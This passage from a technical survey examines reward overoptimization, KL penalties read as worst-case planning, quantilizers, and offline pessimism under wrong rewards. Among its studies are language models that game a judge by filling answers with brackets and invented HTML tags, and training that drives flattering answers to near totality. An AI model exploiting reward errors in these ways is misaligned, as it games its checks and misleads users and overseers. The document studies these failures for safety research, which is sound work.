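The constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly it fades. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, then checked that it still held at n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is a description of the data, and they say it probably fails very close to the starting point.

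None of these runs used a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably change the gold score at that divergence. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. The penalty could still prevent overoptimization by keeping the divergence small.

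Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so the runs without a penalty were still somewhat constrained. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says more generally that explicit penalties often change little in practice, compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

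Later results don't all agree, and one suggests that early stopping can't always replace the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of model against learned reward models and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. A tuned KL penalty still raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over no penalty. They didn't compare the runs at equal KL divergence, and the penalized runs had an extra setting to tune, so this doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result.

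Overoptimization also affects DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data gave better gold scores, but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. They model each answer's true reward as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest reward among that many draws grows only as roughly the square root of log M. Once K exceeds about log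 M, further divergence gains nothing from the data and risks overoptimization.

In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. In the simplest case, where every compared answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the useful KL budget by 2.3 and the achievable gain by about 12 percent. Collecting more comparisons therefore justifies only a slightly looser penalty.

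### Which recipes keep the penalty

Since 2025, several published recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, omits it from the objective but clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. That policy is replaced as training goes on, so small permitted steps can add up to a large departure from the original model. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

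These recipes mostly train on problems where a program can check the final answer. Such a check works about as well on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, so there is less reason to stay near the reference model. A learned reward model or a language model judge can make scoring errors that the policy learns to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues tested all three kinds of reward on Qwen 2.5 models. The first row of the table gives win rates against reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on grade-school math problems.

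| Source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The larger model scored 37.5 percent on the math problems before training, so training against the judge without a penalty ruined its performance. Answers in such runs were full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which misled the judge. With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points, although the researchers hadn't tuned β for the math tasks. Their own alternative did better than the KL penalty in every comparison. It discourages policies whose score changes sharply when the model's parameters shift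 slightly.

Image generators show a similar trade-off. He et al. trained one to render text legibly, using text accuracy as the proxy reward, and also scored its images with a human preference model not used in training. After 600 steps without a penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the preference score fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With a KL penalty (β = 0.01), accuracy reached only 0.86, but the preference score rose slightly, to 9.89.

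Their own method applies the penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images whose proxy scores look most suspicious compared with the scores from two other reward models.

### Resetting the reference

If the reference π_ref is fixed, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and can outweigh the reward, which increasingly holds the policy back. Some recipes therefore replace π_ref from time to time with a copy of the current policy. He et al. do this when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it doesn't. Ackermann et al. usually reset π_ref every 200 steps.

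In theory, resetting is the same as using a weaker penalty. If the first round of training reaches its best policy, that policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β). The second round uses it as the reference and multiplies it by exp(r̂/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( k · r̂(x, y)/β )

which is the best policy for a single round at strength β/k. Five rounds at a β of 0.3 should therefore match one long round at 0.06. For a one-in-a-million answer, the lead needed to reach a probability of one half falls from 4.1 after the first round to 0.83 after the fifth. An answer with zero probability under the original reference still stays at zero.

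Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model in place of people. The proxy scores were about equal where the theory implied they should be. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets, and no fixed β they tried matched it. Lowering β in steps, to β/2 in the second round and β/3 in the third, helped somewhat but also fell short. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 78.1 percent with resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference.

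The algebra describes where each round ends if it runs to completion, not the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that, late in each round, the policy settled where small changes to its parameters barely affected the score, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. They argue that narrow peaks in the score are more likely to be errors, so a policy that avoids them starts the next round with a more reliable reward. Their proof assumes continuous actions, but tokens are discrete, and they acknowledge that a broad region of high scores can also be wrong. Resets also gave higher gold scores even at the same KL divergence from the original model, which limits what we can conclude from the 2022 experiment.

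Resets don't always help. On the same summaries, they made almost no difference to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which won 82.0 percent of its comparisons when trained with resets and 82.5 percent without. They also did little for DPO. On a broader set of instructions, a fixed reference beat resets for the largest model tested, by 52.8 percent to 49.2 percent, and the two methods were within one percentage point of each other for the smaller models.

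## Which reward errors a penalty on departures covers

A KL penalty selects the same policy as planning for the worst case over a particular set of reward functions, even though its formula only compares action probabilities and includes no second reward function. Working out that set shows how wrong the proxy reward can be, and about which actions, before the penalty stops protecting against the error.

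### The set of rewards behind the KL penalty

Start with a single state. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates action a, so that the true reward is r = r̂ − Δ. A negative Δ(a) means that the proxy understates the action. Now consider every error that satisfies

Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

For any such error, the reward that a policy π loses on average is no larger than its KL penalty. To see this, subtract the penalty from the loss and collect everything in one logarithm:

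Σ_a π(a) · Δ(a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · Σ_a π(a) · log( π_ref(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) / π(a) )

An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the right-hand side is at most β · log Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β). The constraint makes that zero or less. The loss equals the penalty when

Δ(a) = β · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

and this error is allowed, because it makes the sum in the constraint exactly 1. It is therefore the worst error in the set for π. With many states, the constraint applies in each state separately, and averaging over the states that π visits gives

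max over π of [ J(π, r̂) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ] = max over π of min over allowed Δ of J(π, r̂ − Δ)

The right-hand side is a maximin objective. The constraint depends only on the reference policy and β, so every policy is evaluated against the same set of rewards, as it would be with an ambiguity set that a designer specified.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a general version of this result for convex penalties. In their version, an imaginary adversary chooses the reward and is penalized for moving it away from the proxy. Brekelmans and colleagues turned the adversary's penalty into the constraint above.

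In the earlier example with two actions, where the proxy assigned 0 to A and 1 to B, training with β = 0.5 raised B's probability from 10 to 45 percent. The worst error for the trained policy lowers B's reward by 0.75 and raises A's by 0.25, which leaves both at about 0.25. The adversary can't gain by changing the rewards further, and the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities.

Another consequence, which Husain and colleagues point out, is that the best penalized policy is also a best policy for the worst-case reward without the penalty. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when both actions are worth 0.25, every policy is a best policy. The same is true over many steps, because all policies earn the same return under the formula they derive for the worst-case reward.

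The worst-case rewards can also be ones no designer would believe. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned 5 for collecting a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the goal, the worst-case reward made the step to the goal less valuable and the steps toward the water more valuable. The constraint requires this pattern because a reward function that overstates the value of one action must understate the value of others in the same state.

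### How large an error the set allows

No term in the constraint's sum can exceed 1, so the proxy can overstate an action by at most

β · log( 1/π_ref(a) )

This equals the lead an answer needs to reach a probability of one half after training. The set therefore stops covering an answer whose reward is overstated at roughly the point where the overstatement alone could raise that answer's probability to one half.

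An action reaches this limit only if the proxy understates the alternatives by a large amount. If all the other rewards are exactly right, even a tiny overstatement falls outside the set. There is still some protection, because subtracting a constant from every Δ(a) brings any error back into the set. For an arbitrary error Δ in a single state, the derivation gives

J(π, r) ≥ J(π, r̂) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − β · log Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β)

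The first two terms on the right are the penalized objective, which is a lower bound on the true return. The last term is how much this bound falls when the error is outside the set. The table shows both quantities for β = 1.

| Reference probability of the action | Largest overstatement in the set | Drop in the floor if this is the only error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
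| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.7 |

The penalty protects against large reward errors on rare actions but gives almost no protection on common ones. With β at 1, if the reference policy takes an action one time in a million, the proxy can be wrong by 13.8 and the floor drops by only 0.7. If it takes the action half the time, an error of 0.7 lowers the floor by 0.4. Once the error exceeds the limit for an action, the floor soon falls by about as much as the error grows. These figures scale with β, so at a β of 0.05 the limit for the action with probability one half is about 0.035.

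Language models benefit less from this than the extreme rarity of any particular long answer suggests, because reward models usually make mistakes about kinds of answers. The constraint then depends on the total probability of all the answers that share the mistake. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 too much to every answer that flatters the user, and the reference model flatters in 30 percent of its answers. At a β of 0.05, the set allows an overstatement of only 0.06. If flattering and plain answers are otherwise equally good, training raises the share of flattering answers to more than 99.9 percent.

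The constraint also limits the proxy's average error on the reference policy's own behavior. Applying the rule about logarithms again gives

Σ_a π_ref(a) · Δ(a) ≤ 0

so no reward in the set scores the reference policy's actions lower, on average, than the proxy does. In other words, the KL penalty takes for granted that the proxy doesn't flatter the reference policy.

The two sales scripts show what happens when that assumption is wrong. Miscounted refunds had raised script A's recorded success rate from 0.2 to 0.6, while script C's rate of 0.5 was correct. If the reference policy uses each script half the time and β is 0.1, the trained policy uses A for 73 percent of calls. Its penalized objective is 0.56, but its true success rate is 0.28, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.35. If the reference policy had used A for only 1 percent of calls, the same training with the same error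 in the proxy would have raised that share to 2.7 percent and lowered the true success rate from 0.497 to 0.492.

### What the floor guarantees

If the true reward is inside the set, the policy's true return is at least the value of its penalized objective. This guarantee holds for every policy, including one from a training run that stopped early. It applies only to the average return, so individual outcomes can be much worse.

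It also does not ensure that the trained policy improves on the reference policy. The set allows unlimited understatement, so it includes a reward under which A is worth 10 and B is worth 1. The reference policy, which nearly always picks A, would earn 9.1 under that reward. The trained policy would earn 5.9, which is far above its floor of 0.25 but below what the reference policy would earn.

Raising β enlarges the set and lowers the floor. When β is close to zero, the set contains only rewards at least as high as the proxy for every action the reference policy might take, and the worst of these is the proxy itself. When β is very large, the set allows nearly any error that doesn't overstate the reference policy's average reward, and the only safe choice is to copy the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the set for two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. At a β of 10, its boundary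 was almost a straight line with a slope set by the ratio of the two reference probabilities, as the large-β limit implies.

The floor also depends on where the penalty is zero. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which is the same, apart from a constant, as a KL penalty toward a policy that picks every action equally often. The constant doesn't change the best policy, but it shifts the set of rewards so far that every reward in it is higher than the proxy for every action. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of the entropy form had suggested that more regularization could make a policy less robust. With the KL form, more regularization gives a larger set.

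Husain and colleagues tested the entropy bonus on two simulated control tasks. For a swinging pendulum, they added about 5 to the training reward wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, which overstated the reward for bad positions. For the running robot HalfCheetah, they added about 3 wherever the reward was zero or negative. In both tasks, policies trained with a moderate bonus earned more true reward than policies trained without one, while a large bonus hurt performance. These results agree with the theory, but the bonus also makes training smoother and increases exploration, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from robustness. The reference policy was also random behavior, not observed behavior.

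### Worst cases measured against the reference policy

If the aim is to avoid doing worse than the reference policy, the designer can build that comparison into the objective:

max over π of min over r in R of [ J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) ]

As before, if R contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, the best plan is to copy the reference policy. For any other policy π, the worst reward assigns −1 wherever π spends more time than the reference policy and 1 wherever it spends less. This makes the worst case

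− Σ over s and a of | d_π(s, a) − d_ref(s, a) |

where d_π and d_ref are the two occupancy measures. Suppose the delivery robot changes from 60 percent corridors, 39 percent offices and 1 percent staircase to 50, 30 and 20. Counting only states, its worst case is −(0.10 + 0.09 + 0.19), or −0.38.

A smaller set can also make a guaranteed gain impossible. If R contains the negative of every reward in it, any gain over the reference policy under one reward is an equal loss under its negative, so no policy can have a worst-case gain above zero. The planner can guarantee an improvement only if the designer excludes some rewards without also excluding their negatives.

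*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) shows that a learner can be sure of improving on the expert without knowing how much each feature of the reward matters. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and safety for a car. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's average features, which guarantees that the learner's reward is close to the expert's, even if the expert does badly. Syed and Schapire also assumed that no weight is negative, meaning that no feature is bad. Suppose the expert scores 0.60 on progress and 0.80 on safety, and another policy scores 0.70 and 0.85. For any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the other policy is better by at least 0.05. If weights could be negative, progress could have a weight of −1 and safety a weight of 0, and the same policy would be worse by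 0.10.

Their algorithm finds such a policy by playing a repeated game. It chooses weights, computes the best policy for them, and then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. The result is never much worse than the expert and can be a good deal better. Syed and Schapire also note that adding the negative of each feature to the list restores the broader class of rewards that Abbeel and Ng allowed. This removes the promise of improvement, because the set of rewards is symmetric again.

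Several imitation methods use the same kind of game without any proxy reward. Husain and colleagues show that minimizing the KL divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and an expert's is equivalent to a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses a reward that keeps the best attainable return low, but incurs a large penalty for assigning low rewards to what the expert does. Another method limits how sharply the reward can change between similar situations. In both cases, copying the expert protects the learner when it has almost no information about the reward.

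### Offline pessimism as a worst case over value functions

Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning also fits this pattern, although the worst case there is usually over value functions. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy π in three steps:

1. Start with a large class of candidate value functions f(s, a).
2. Keep those that fit the log, meaning that f(s, a) is close to the logged reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the next state when π acts there.
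3. Score π by the lowest value that any remaining function gives it in the starting state.

They then choose the policy with the highest score:

max over π of min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π)

Here s₀ is the starting state and F_π is the set of functions that survive the second step.

Each of these functions f implies a reward r_f(s, a), which is f(s, a) minus the discounted value that f gives the next state under π. If r_f were the reward, f would be the value function of π. Because f fits the log, r_f is close to the logged reward where data are plentiful, but it can vary as far as the class of candidates permits where there are none. So this form of pessimism is maximin over rewards that agree with the log on familiar behavior and are largely unconstrained elsewhere. The KL set has a similar shape, but it widens gradually as actions become rarer.

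Xie and colleagues' method improves on PEVI mainly by requiring one function to fit all the data at once. It takes the minimum only once, at the start, whereas PEVI's separate penalties add up over a long task even if the estimates could not all be too high together. When values are linear in d features and there are few actions, the method needs about 1/d as much data as PEVI. Its loss relative to a well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of log entries. It can even compete with a poorly covered policy if the surviving functions agree about the missing region. The exact method is too slow for large problems, so they also give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

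None of this helps with wrong reward labels in well-covered states, because every value function still under consideration has to fit them. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the method to learning from human preferences. Its pessimistic step takes a reward function as input, so any error in that reward passes into every value function the step considers.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine this approach with a comparison to the behavior policy. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy against a critic, which is a network that estimates values:

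critic: choose f to minimize L(π, f) + λ · Bellman error of f on the log

policy: choose π to maximize L(π, f)

L(π, f) is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the logged data, which is how much better π's action is than the logged one according to f. Training the critic favors estimates that make π look worse than the behavior policy, and λ sets how closely those estimates must fit the logged rewards and transitions.

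Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behavior policy for any λ of zero or more. They assume that the candidates include the correct value function for every policy under consideration, and that the behavior policy is one of those policies. The correct function has no Bellman error, so the critic's minimum can't be higher than the true advantage of π over the behavior policy. For the behavior policy, L is zero for every candidate function. A policy that maximizes L therefore has a true advantage of at least zero.

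When λ is zero, the critic does not use the logged rewards. If the class of candidates is rich enough, the policy then imitates the behavior policy, as in the games with no proxy. Raising λ makes the critic use the rewards and allows larger improvements. λ therefore sets where the method falls between imitation and pessimism.

The same proof shows what happens if the logged reward r̂ is wrong. The value function for the true reward no longer fits the log perfectly, and its Bellman error is the average squared difference between the two rewards. Provided that this function is among the candidates,

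J(π̂, r) ≥ J(π_ref, r) − λ · (average of (r̂ − r)² over the log)

where π̂ is the learned policy. In the sales example with equal use of the two scripts, the average squared error is 0.08, so at a λ of 1 the true success rate can fall by at most 0.08. At a λ of 10 the bound is 0.8, which is no use for a rate between 0 and 1. Trusting the labels less limits the damage they can do, but it also limits what the agent can learn from them.

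In one simulated task, Cheng and colleagues report that ATAC outperformed the behavior policy for values of λ from 0.01 to 10. A version without the comparison to the behavior policy did so only in a narrow range. The rewards in these tests were correct, so the results are stronger evidence that the method helps with missing data than that it helps with wrong reward labels.

### Quantilizers

The KL penalty limits an average of log-ratios, which still allows a large ratio for a single action. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer caps the ratio itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of what the reference policy would do, and picks at random from that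 fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities.

If q is 0.01, the quantilizer could collect 1,000 trades that human traders might make, keep the ten with the highest expected profit and choose one of them at random. No trade becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is among human trades. If one human trade in a million would cause a crash, at most about one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's trades would.

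More generally, let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy omits, with c(a) never below zero. Each action's probability is at most π_ref(a)/q, so

Σ_a π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a π_ref(a) · c(a)

The bound requires no knowledge of what the cost is or which actions carry it.

This is a worst-case plan too. Suppose the designer is willing to assume only that the reference policy's average hidden cost is at most k. The worst possibility for a policy π is that the entire cost falls on the action whose probability π has increased by the largest factor. Its worst-case return is then

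J(π, r̂) − k · max over a of π(a)/π_ref(a)

which has the form of a proxy return minus a penalty on departures. For any given cap on the ratio, the way to get the most proxy reward is to raise the highest-ranked actions to the cap and drop the rest, and that is what a quantilizer does.

The assumed errors can be far larger than those in the KL set. An action with reference probability p can have a hidden harm of k/p, while the KL set allows its reward to be overstated by β · log(1/p). If k is 0.01, a one-in-a-million action can have a hidden harm of 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. Another policy with about the same divergence could take a one-in-a-million action 38 percent of the time, which would multiply that action's expected harm by 380,000 instead of the quantilizer's 100.

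Whether a quantilizer is the right choice depends on what the designer is willing to assume about hidden effects. If they can be benefits as well as costs, with no limit on either, a huge cost on one action can cancel a huge benefit on another in the reference policy's average, so only an exact copy of the reference policy has a guaranteed minimum. If no action has a hidden cost above some small known amount, maximizing the proxy loses at most that amount, and there is little reason to stay close. The quantilizer suits the case in between, where rare actions might be disastrous and the designer has good reason to think ordinary behavior has almost no hidden costs. Even then, the designer has to guess k to choose q sensibly. If the reference policy's average hidden cost is 0.001, a q of 0.01 allows an expected cost of 0.1, and a q of 0.001 allows a cost of 1.

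### Where the two hedges differ

Mathematically, then, staying close is a form of worst-case planning, and a designer who picks a reference policy and a β has also picked a set of rewards. That set isn't unique. Brekelmans and colleagues compare theirs with a smaller one from Derman, Geist and Mannor that leads to the same penalized objective. The bounds of the smaller set depend on the policy under evaluation, so no one could list its rewards in advance. We can use the equivalence to see which errors a penalty covers, but it doesn't mean that the designer believes in that particular set.

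Calling the two approaches alternatives is still reasonable because they use different information. An explicit ambiguity set is built from what people suspect about the reward, while a penalty treats how rarely the reference policy takes an action as a stand-in for doubt. Someone who suspects that the sales software miscounts refunds can add a second candidate reward with refunds removed. Script A's worst case is then 0.2 and script C's is 0.5, so the maximin policy always uses C. No choice of β would produce that policy with the original proxy, since even a very strong penalty only brings the policy back to using each script half the time.

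The penalty does better with errors that nobody has thought of. In the lava example, the designer had to supply a space of rewards that included penalties for lava. A penalty for departing from the behavior of a robot that almost never entered lava would have discouraged entering it without anyone listing the hazard, as long as β was large enough to outweigh the proxy's mistake. So explicit sets of rewards are better suited to suspected errors in common behavior, and penalties on departures are better suited to unsuspected errors in rare behavior.

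Because both are worst-case plans, they can also be added together:

max over π of [ min over r in R of J(π, r) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ]

This is maximin over every combination of a reward in R and an allowed error Δ. With the two candidate rewards for the sales calls and a β of 0.1, the combined plan uses script A for about 5 percent of calls, compared with 73 percent under the penalty alone.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply this combination to preference training. They keep the KL penalty but replace the reward model's single score with a distribution of plausible scores, then let an adversary shift that distribution downward, subject to a penalty for the shift. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the policy trains on m − v/(2β). At a β of 0.1, an answer with a mean score of 0.6 and a variance of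 0.04 counts as 0.4. The deduction depends on how uncertain the score is, so even an answer that the reference policy often produces can receive a large one. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, but they say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal. The deduction does not correct an error that all the plausible scores share, and the KL penalty gives little further protection when the reference policy often produces the affected answers.

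## When pessimism gives good behavior from a wrong reward

Pessimism sometimes produces good behavior even when every reward in the log is wrong. Li and colleagues found this after training about 16,000 offline agents, most of them on logs whose rewards the researchers had replaced. They attribute it to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic agent avoids situations that the log doesn't cover, and for some logs, every policy that avoids those situations also does the task well.

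### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained five algorithms on the altered logs: ATAC, CQL, IQL, PSPI (the practical version of Xie and colleagues' method) and the decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent history and a target return.

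Fifteen of the logs came from D4RL, a standard collection recorded from simulated robots. Hopper hops on one leg, Walker2d walks on two, and HalfCheetah runs. Another fifteen came from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. For each combination, the researchers trained ten agents with the final settings and tested each in 50 episodes. The table gives average true scores for ATAC on some of the D4RL logs, again on a scale from random (0) to expert (100).

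| Source of the log | Log's own average | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
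| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert policy | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium log, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than agents trained with the true one, and about 40 points higher than imitation. Hopper's true reward gives 1 for each step the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. The negated reward is the most surprising case, because an agent that could experiment freely would do best under it by falling over at once. But agents trained on this log with the negated reward stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 for agents trained with the true reward and 457 in the log.

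### How pessimism keeps an agent inside the log

Among the rewards that offline pessimism guards against is one that matches the logged labels but subtracts a large cost for every step outside the log. A policy can do well in the worst case only if it also does well under this reward, so it must almost never leave the log. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

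max over π of J(π, r̂), where π never takes an action in a state where the log lacks that action

Suppose a task lasts 20 steps, every move has a predictable result, and the logged reward r̂, whether right or wrong, lies between −1 and 1. Two runs can then differ by at most 40 in total reward, so a penalty above 40 for departing from the logged behavior outweighs any possible gain in r̂. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI, a version of MOPO and several other methods, but not CQL, IQL or the decision transformer.

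An action can appear in the log and still violate the constraint, because the constraint applies to the whole future and the action may lead to a state where the recordings stop. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. It earns 1 for reaching the key, and can then stay there. It loses 1 for touching lava and 0.01 for any other step. Of the 500 runs in the log, 100 take the best route to the key and 400 go into the lava, at which point recording stopped.

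An imitator that takes the most common action in each state follows the 400 bad runs and scores −1.19. PEVI, the count-based method, gets the best possible score of 0.92 whether it is given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

The arithmetic is simplest when every reward is zero. The count penalty is unnecessary here because the same move always has the same result. Without it, Li and colleagues' version of PEVI assigns −1 to any state where the log contains no action. The lava runs end in such a state, so the route to the lava is worth −1. The key runs continue to the last step, so the route to the key is worth 0. PEVI's policy therefore goes to the key, even though no label marks it as good.

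The useful information came from whoever stopped the recordings at the lava. If those runs had continued for all 20 steps, both routes would be worth 0, and with negated rewards PEVI would choose the lava.

### When the data make up for a wrong reward

Li and colleagues call a log positively biased if policies that stay inside it do well under the true reward even when the labels are wrong. They consider a class of reward functions that might have produced the labels and, for each function, the policies with the highest return under that function among those that stay in the log. The log is 1/ε-positively biased if the true return of every such policy is within ε of the best possible.

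The theorem assumes that the log covers the best policy, π\*, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Whichever reward in the class supplied the labels, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

J(π\*, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ ε + a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism

It also has only a small chance of leaving the states in the log.

Unlike an ambiguity set, the class need not contain the true reward, but the data must rule out bad policies. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. A designer who is unsure of the proxy reward may have trouble confirming either condition.

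Positive bias can arise in several ways. If the log comes from an optimal policy, a new policy can stay inside it only by behaving optimally. If people stop runs that are going badly, longer runs tend to be better. Li and colleagues call this length bias. In Hopper's medium log, for example, a run ended when the robot fell, so its score was almost proportional to its length.

Pessimism can produce bad behavior even when the logged behavior is good on average. Suppose an expert takes a disastrous action 1 percent of the time and the run continues afterward. An imitator will copy the action about 1 percent of the time, but a pessimistic agent trained on negated rewards could take it at every opportunity, since the log contains examples of it.

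### Where wrong rewards still do harm

HalfCheetah can't fall, so every run in its logs lasts 1,000 steps and run length doesn't indicate quality. With wrong rewards, ATAC only about matched imitation on the medium log. On the mixed log, it scored about 20 points below the log's average, because the log contains many poor full-length runs. IQL's score on the mixed log fell from 94.8 with the true reward to 37.9 with the negated one. The expert log is the exception, since nearly everything in it is worth copying.

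CQL's failures on Walker2d are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they also removed the final transition of any run that ended in a fall. They then repeated the tests with the true reward and the same transitions removed.

| Walker2d log | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium policy | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
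| Training history | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Expert policy | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

Once the falls were gone, CQL failed on the first three logs even with the correct reward, so the wrong labels can't be the main cause of its failure. The researchers suspect that its value estimates become unstable when no endings are marked.

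The same check weakens one of the favorable results. On Hopper's random log, removing the falls raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8. This increase accounts for most of the apparent advantage of the zero and random rewards on that log, although ATAC still scored higher with the negated reward, at 30.5. On Hopper's medium log without the falls, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward, only slightly below its scores with the wrong rewards.

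Li and colleagues removed the falls because learning programs treat a marked ending as a state that lasts forever. Leaving them in would have made lying on the ground a familiar state in which an agent could safely remain. In Meta-World, they instead ended each run on success and marked the ending, so that staying at the goal counted as familiar. The original Meta-World runs all last 500 steps whether they succeed or fail, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. The bias can therefore depend on how someone who knows what success looks like records the end of a run.

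The Meta-World results were mixed even with these endings. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for ATAC with the true reward and 83 to 92 percent for ATAC with wrong rewards. On opening a drawer, imitation succeeded 88 percent of the time, but ATAC reached only 72 percent with the true reward and 35 to 69 percent with wrong ones. CQL's success at opening a door fell from 82 percent with the true reward to 12 percent or less with wrong ones. The decision transformer's scores barely changed with the reward on most tasks, possibly because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns, so they are weak evidence about pessimism.

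The researchers also used the true reward to choose each algorithm's settings, which a designer who has only a proxy couldn't do. For each log and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings per algorithm and kept the one with the best true score. This search set λ, ATAC's weight on fitting the logged rewards, to 10 or 100 on seven of the 15 D4RL logs with the true reward, but on only one with negated rewards. In effect, the researchers used the true reward to judge how far to trust the logged rewards. The final scores came from fresh training runs, so they aren't just lucky trials, but they probably overstate what pessimism would achieve without this tuning.

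### Why broader data can increase sensitivity to the reward

If an agent can only choose policies that its logged data supports, the reward labels only affect which of those policies it chooses. Adding data can't remove any of them, but it can add policies that are better or worse than all the existing ones. With the true reward, the agent would choose the best available policy, but a wrong reward could lead it to choose any of them.

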